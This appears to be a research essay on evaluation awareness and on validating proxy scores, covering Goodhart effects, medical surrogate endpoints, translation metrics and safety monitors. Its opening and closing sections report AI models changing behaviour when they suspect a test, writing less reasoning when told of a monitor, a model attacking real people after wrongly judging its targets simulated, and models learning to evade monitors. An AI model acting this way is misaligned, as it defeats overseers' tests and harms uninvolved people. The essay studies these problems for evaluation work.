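A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told a monitor was watching, so a monitor's score could depend on whether the agents have been told about the monitor.

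Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs. If all the runs are informative, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only 40 runs are informative, and the true rate could be as high as about 7%. This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless.

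The important question is therefore how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of Mythos 5.2 from its automated audits. In 43% of them, the investigator found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how large these effects were, or whether they made the model behave better or worse.

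Researchers can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by changing that suspicion while keeping the task the same. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour became more common, though the suppression may have affected other concepts too.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of cybersecurity skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

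A monitor that accepted the model's stated reasons would have treated these attacks as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in such tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested.

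## When can a proxy score be trusted?

Developers can trust a proxy score if it has predicted how well similar tools work in practice, but only for the purpose for which it was tested. A score that can identify a very bad tool may still be useless for choosing between two decent ones. A score can also stop predicting how well tools work once developers start trying to raise it.

### Three uses of a score

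Developers use scores to predict whether a tool will be useful, to choose among tools, and as targets to optimise. Choosing requires stronger evidence than predicting, and optimising requires the strongest.

A score can support a rough prediction if higher-scoring tools tend to be more useful across the whole range from bad to good. To support a choice, it has to rank the candidates correctly, and they are usually much more alike than tools across that whole range. For well-matched reward models used in PPO training, *RewardBench 2* scores supported a rough prediction but not a choice. A score used as a target has to keep tracking usefulness while developers change the tool to raise the score. The reconstruction reward of natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) stopped tracking usefulness on some audit tests.

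Even a prediction leaves a lot of uncertainty at typical correlations. If score and usefulness are normally distributed, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then

expected usefulness = r × score

where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a tool whose score is two standard deviations above average should be one standard deviation above average in usefulness. Individual tools vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87, so about one in eight tools with this high score is less useful than average.

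### Pooled correlations and small samples

A correlation across many kinds of tool may not hold within any one kind. Here are invented results for nine tools from three families.

| Family | Proxy scores of its three tools | Audits each tool solves, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 55, 60 | 30, 25, 20 |
| B | 65, 70, 75 | 45, 40, 35 |
| C | 80, 85, 90 | 60, 55, 50 |

Each family contributes 8 to the sum of squared rank differences, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 24) / (9 × 80) = 0.80 across all nine tools, but ρ = −1 within each family. The score correctly ranks family C above family A, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring tool in family C gets the worst of the three.

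A proxy score can correlate positively with usefulness across families of methods but negatively within each family. This can happen when newer families are better in every way, while some setting within each family raises the score but reduces usefulness. Window size was such a setting for Chiu and colleagues' word vectors. Developers therefore need to know how the score correlates with usefulness for the kind of choice they face, whether between families or between settings within one.

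That correlation is hard to measure with few tools. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation comes from converting r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of tools, and converting both ends back. The table shows the result for an observed correlation of 0.70.

| Number of tools | 95% confidence interval |
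|---|---|
| 6 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

With six tools, the data fit both a nearly perfect proxy score and a slightly misleading one. The formula also assumes that the tools are independent, so thirty variants of three designs give a developer less evidence than the third row indicates.

### What choosing by a proxy gains

The more tools are compared, the higher the best score is expected to be. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51. Multiplying this figure by the correlation between score and usefulness gives the winner's expected usefulness, also in standard deviations above the mean.

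| Number of tools | Chosen by usefulness itself | Chosen by a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Choosing the best-scoring of 10 tools is clearly better than choosing at random, although the chosen tool still has about a one-in-five chance of being less useful than average. Picking the best of 100 tools by this proxy gains about as much as picking the best of six random tools after testing them thoroughly in use. Which takes less effort depends on the tools, but the proxy's advantage is smaller than the ease of scoring suggests.

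Combining a proxy score with tests in use works much better than either alone. If a developer scores 100 tools with the proxy, tests the top five in use and keeps the best, the chosen tool's expected usefulness is about 2.0. Choosing by the proxy alone gives 1.25, and testing five random tools gives 1.16.

### How optimisation breaks the connection

These figures assume that the relationship between score and usefulness stays the same however hard the developer searches. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of "Goodhart effect", meaning cases where optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

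The arithmetic above already includes the regressional kind. If a score is the sum of usefulness and random error, the top scorer probably has both high usefulness and an error in its favor. The best-scoring of 100 tools is 2.51 standard deviations above average in score but only 1.25 in usefulness. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It treats this kind as the easiest to overcome because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. With normal error, the top scorer is still the best choice, even though its score exaggerates its usefulness.

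The top scorer can be a bad choice if very large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same kind of proxy, the sum of the goal and an error. If the error is normally distributed, optimising the proxy does little damage. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

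Suppose usefulness is normally distributed, and the chance of an error above x standard deviations is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Among 10 tools, the most useful is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the largest error is typically about 2.5. Among 1,000 tools, the most useful is about 3.2 above average, and the largest error is typically about 11. The tool with the highest score among 1,000 therefore usually has a very large error and is, on average, only slightly more useful than a random one. Past a certain point, choosing from more tools leads to a less useful choice on average.

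In the extremal kind, the relationship between the proxy and the target is different at extreme values. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so measured wind speed no longer predicts damage in the same way. This might explain why many of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested picked worse programming solutions as the number of candidates grew. Normal error alone cannot explain that result, because with normal error, extra candidates cannot make the winner worse on average.

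The causal kind arises when someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher trains pupils in test-taking instead of the subject. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. This description also fits the techniques that spread word vectors more evenly, which raised the vectors' similarity scores but lowered their accuracy on film reviews.

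The adversarial kind involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

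### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory value, in place of the outcome that matters to patients. After a heart attack, people with many premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths.

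The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this hope under favourable conditions, because it compared drug and placebo only in patients whose premature beats the drugs had already suppressed. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, premature beats, but more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%.

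Two years earlier, the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a criterion for valid surrogates in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The number of premature beats failed this test because the drugs also affected survival in some way that the number did not reflect. A surrogate must also carry information about the outcome; otherwise, a coin flip would pass the test.

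For AI tools, the "treatment" is whatever the developer changed. The criterion requires that tools with equal scores be equally useful, however they got those scores. Reward models for PPO training do not meet this criterion, because a developer needs to know the base model as well as the benchmark score to judge how useful they are.

Few surrogates satisfy the criterion exactly, and a finite trial can show that a surrogate fails it but can't prove that it meets it. Buyse and colleagues proposed a more practical test in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments* (2000). They collected many trials and checked whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. A tool developer could similarly correlate changes in score with changes in usefulness across past design changes. If the score will be an optimisation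 target, this is more relevant than correlating score with usefulness across finished tools. For example, Steed and colleagues' bias scores partly predicted which occupations a program would treat unfairly, but lowering the scores hardly made it fairer.

### Checking the scores every year

Machine translation has one of the longest-running programmes for validating proxy scores. Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared automatic metrics every year. People rate translations from many systems, and the organisers check how well each metric agrees with the ratings. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts how many word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation.

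*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few unusually bad systems were responsible for much of the agreement between machine translation metrics and human ratings, which had looked excellent for years. These are the metrics' Pearson correlations with human ratings for 22 English–German systems in 2019.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
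| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 gave a terrible system a low score, but its scores for the other 20 had no relationship with human ratings. An outlier can also lower a correlation. For Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation with human ratings rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues left out one system.

They identified outliers by the human ratings alone, with the formula

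z = (rating − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and removed any system with a z beyond ±2.5. For ratings of 20, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55 and 57, the median is 52 and the median distance from it is 3. The system rated 20 has a z of −32 / 4.45 = −7.2, so it is an outlier, while the one rated 57 has a z of 1.1. Using medians matters because an extreme value inflates the ordinary standard deviation and so partly hides itself. If a metric gives a terrible system a high score, though, removing that system hides a real fault, so researchers should report both figures.

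Correlations based on only a few systems were also unreliable. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 across the German–English systems that people had ranked second to fifth, but −1 across those ranked first to fourth. Mathur and colleagues also looked at pairs of systems, since researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. A difference of one or two BLEU points, the improvement that papers usually reported, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Using several metrics gave limited protection, because more than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all five.

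WMT's organisers have since changed their methods. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured agreement on pairs of systems with a score that accounts for the certainty of each comparison. They included two "sentinel" metrics that lack essential information. The one given only the original text scored 0.509, about the same as guessing. A high score for a sentinel would have meant that the test was too easy.

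GPT-4.1 did best at comparing translation systems, scoring 0.849, while chrF, a simple metric that counts shared character sequences, scored 0.789. On individual passages, chrF scored higher than GPT-4.1, 0.554 to 0.489. The better metric therefore depended on whether the user wanted to compare systems or judge individual passages.

Some translation systems use metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that an automatic ranking may favour systems that re-rank their outputs, and leaves the official ranking to human judges. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems likely to have been tuned on metrics, COMET22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770. COMET22 is a popular target for optimisation. Agreement barely changed for chrF, which few developers optimise for. They advise developers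 not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

Their results also show that a repeatable difference in score is not always meaningful. A BLEU difference of 0.87 gives 80% confidence that it is statistically significant for BLEU, but it takes a difference of 3.0 to be 80% confident that people would also see a significant difference in quality. Chanin's thresholds for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are like the 0.87 figure. A developer can use them to judge whether a difference in score is real, but not whether it matters to a user.

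Metrics that agreed well with human ratings on average could still miss very bad translations. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the wrong alphabet, and the automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation did not flag them. A second human rater had an F-score of 86% at finding the worst Serbian translations, which people had rated below 10 out of 100. The best automatic rater had an F-score of 74%, and chrF had 17%.

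Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, reproduces WMT's results for 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with people more than chrF did, both on systems (0.924 to 0.890) and on individual passages (0.736 to 0.601), where language models had done poorly in 2025. The two years are not directly comparable, because the languages and the passage-level measure changed. Translators also wrote the 2025 references from scratch, whereas WMT (2026) announced references made by editing or selecting machine translations. Even so, a developer who relied on the 2025 finding might now be using the wrong metric.

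A metric's validation can easily stop applying when the judge changes. Tencent's metric, TransRubric, did slightly better than the official entries on WMT's data with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. But Tencent compared translation models using two other judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the models being compared, and its thinking version came first. That version came fourth with an unrelated judge and a different metric, though the top scores there were close. Tencent did compare the two judges with ten human annotators. The judges were reliable, in that their repeated scores of the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, against 15.6 across the annotators. They were much less valid, since they chose the same translation as the experts in only 59.9% of pairs.

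### A validation procedure

Together, the statistics and the medical and translation examples suggest the following procedure.

1. **Name the decision and the outcome.** For example, the decision might be which SAE to give an auditing agent, and the outcome how many more hidden behaviours the agent finds with it than with plain chat.
2. **Choose the tools.** Include several variants from each family under consideration, a simple baseline, and a control that cannot be useful, such as an SAE with random weights.
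3. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Choose the main score and its settings before seeing any outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 29 independent tools.
4. **Measure everything more than once.** Repeated runs show how much of the variation in both score and outcome is noise. People who judge the outcome should not know the scores.
5. **Compute correlations within each family, then across families.** Plot the results, give confidence intervals, and repeat the calculation without outliers.
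6. **Count the wrong decisions.** For every pair of tools, check whether the one with the higher score was more useful, and find how large the gap must be before the score is usually right.
7. **Test the score under optimisation.** Raise it in the way developers would, go further than they plan to, and measure the outcome along the way. Keep at least one outcome measure that nobody trains on.
8. **Repeat the study** when the tools, the models under inspection or the users change, and again after developers start optimising for the score.

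The correlation across families in step 5 is enough for a rough prediction. Choosing between similar tools also requires the correlation within their family and the number of wrong decisions. A score is suitable as a target only if it passes step 7, and only up to the amount of optimisation that the study covered.

### Why safety tools are harder to validate

Researchers could check word vectors against sentences that people had labelled, and largely agreed on which labels were right, but nobody has such labels for what a language model represents or why it acts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a translation program use the masculine form for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" explain the neuron equally well, but only the first explanation means that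 the program is biased. Telling the two explanations apart requires data that includes female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite an SAE feature for refusing requests. Researchers found this feature in chat data, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

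Serious failures are also rare, whereas every sentence tests a part-of-speech tagger many times. To measure a monitor's detection rate to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 96 real cases. If one transcript in 10,000 contains the failure, they would have to check roughly 960,000 transcripts to find them. They can plant failures instead, but planted failures may not resemble natural ones, and planting them takes a lot of work. Even AuditBench compared only 13 sets of tools, and a correlation of 0.5 across 13 sets has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.82.

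The users of safety tools change quickly. A new auditing agent may get more out of a tool than the previous agent did, or may no longer need it. A study of uplift can therefore go out of date even if the tool and the model it inspects stay the same.

Unlike word vectors, a language model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. This makes the adversarial Goodhart effect possible even when no developer is dishonest. If developers train a model until a monitor stops flagging it, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may have learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Developers cannot tell which from the monitor's score. Lavie and colleagues' advice to evaluate with metrics that were not used in training applies here too, but an independent monitor may miss the same misbehavior.

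### Where intrinsic scores are still the best evidence

Some intrinsic scores directly measure a practical burden or a requirement, so they need little validation. For example, a monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic determines how many transcripts people must read. A monitor that raises more alarms than its reviewers can check is unsuitable, whatever else it does well. Tests with known answers can also rule out tools. If an SAE cannot recover features from simple artificial activations, its developer has little reason to expect it to recover them from a language model's activations. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the SAE will work on a language model, since real activations may be harder.

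Intrinsic scores are also the obvious way to screen a large number of early designs before testing a few in use. Several scores are better than one if they make different mistakes. If two scores each have a correlation of r with usefulness and a correlation of c with each other, the best weighted sum of them has a correlation of

r × √(2 / (1 + c))

with usefulness. For two scores with correlations of 0.5, this is 0.63 when c is 0.25, but only 0.53 when c is 0.8. A second judge built from a similar language model may therefore add little.

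An extrinsic test is sometimes impossible because the outcome lies in the future or would be too dangerous to provoke. Nobody can measure how often a monitor will catch sabotage by a model that does not exist yet. Developers then have to rely on intrinsic scores and imitation tasks. They can still use them conservatively, by treating a bad score as a reason to hold a model back and keeping other safeguards even when the score is good.
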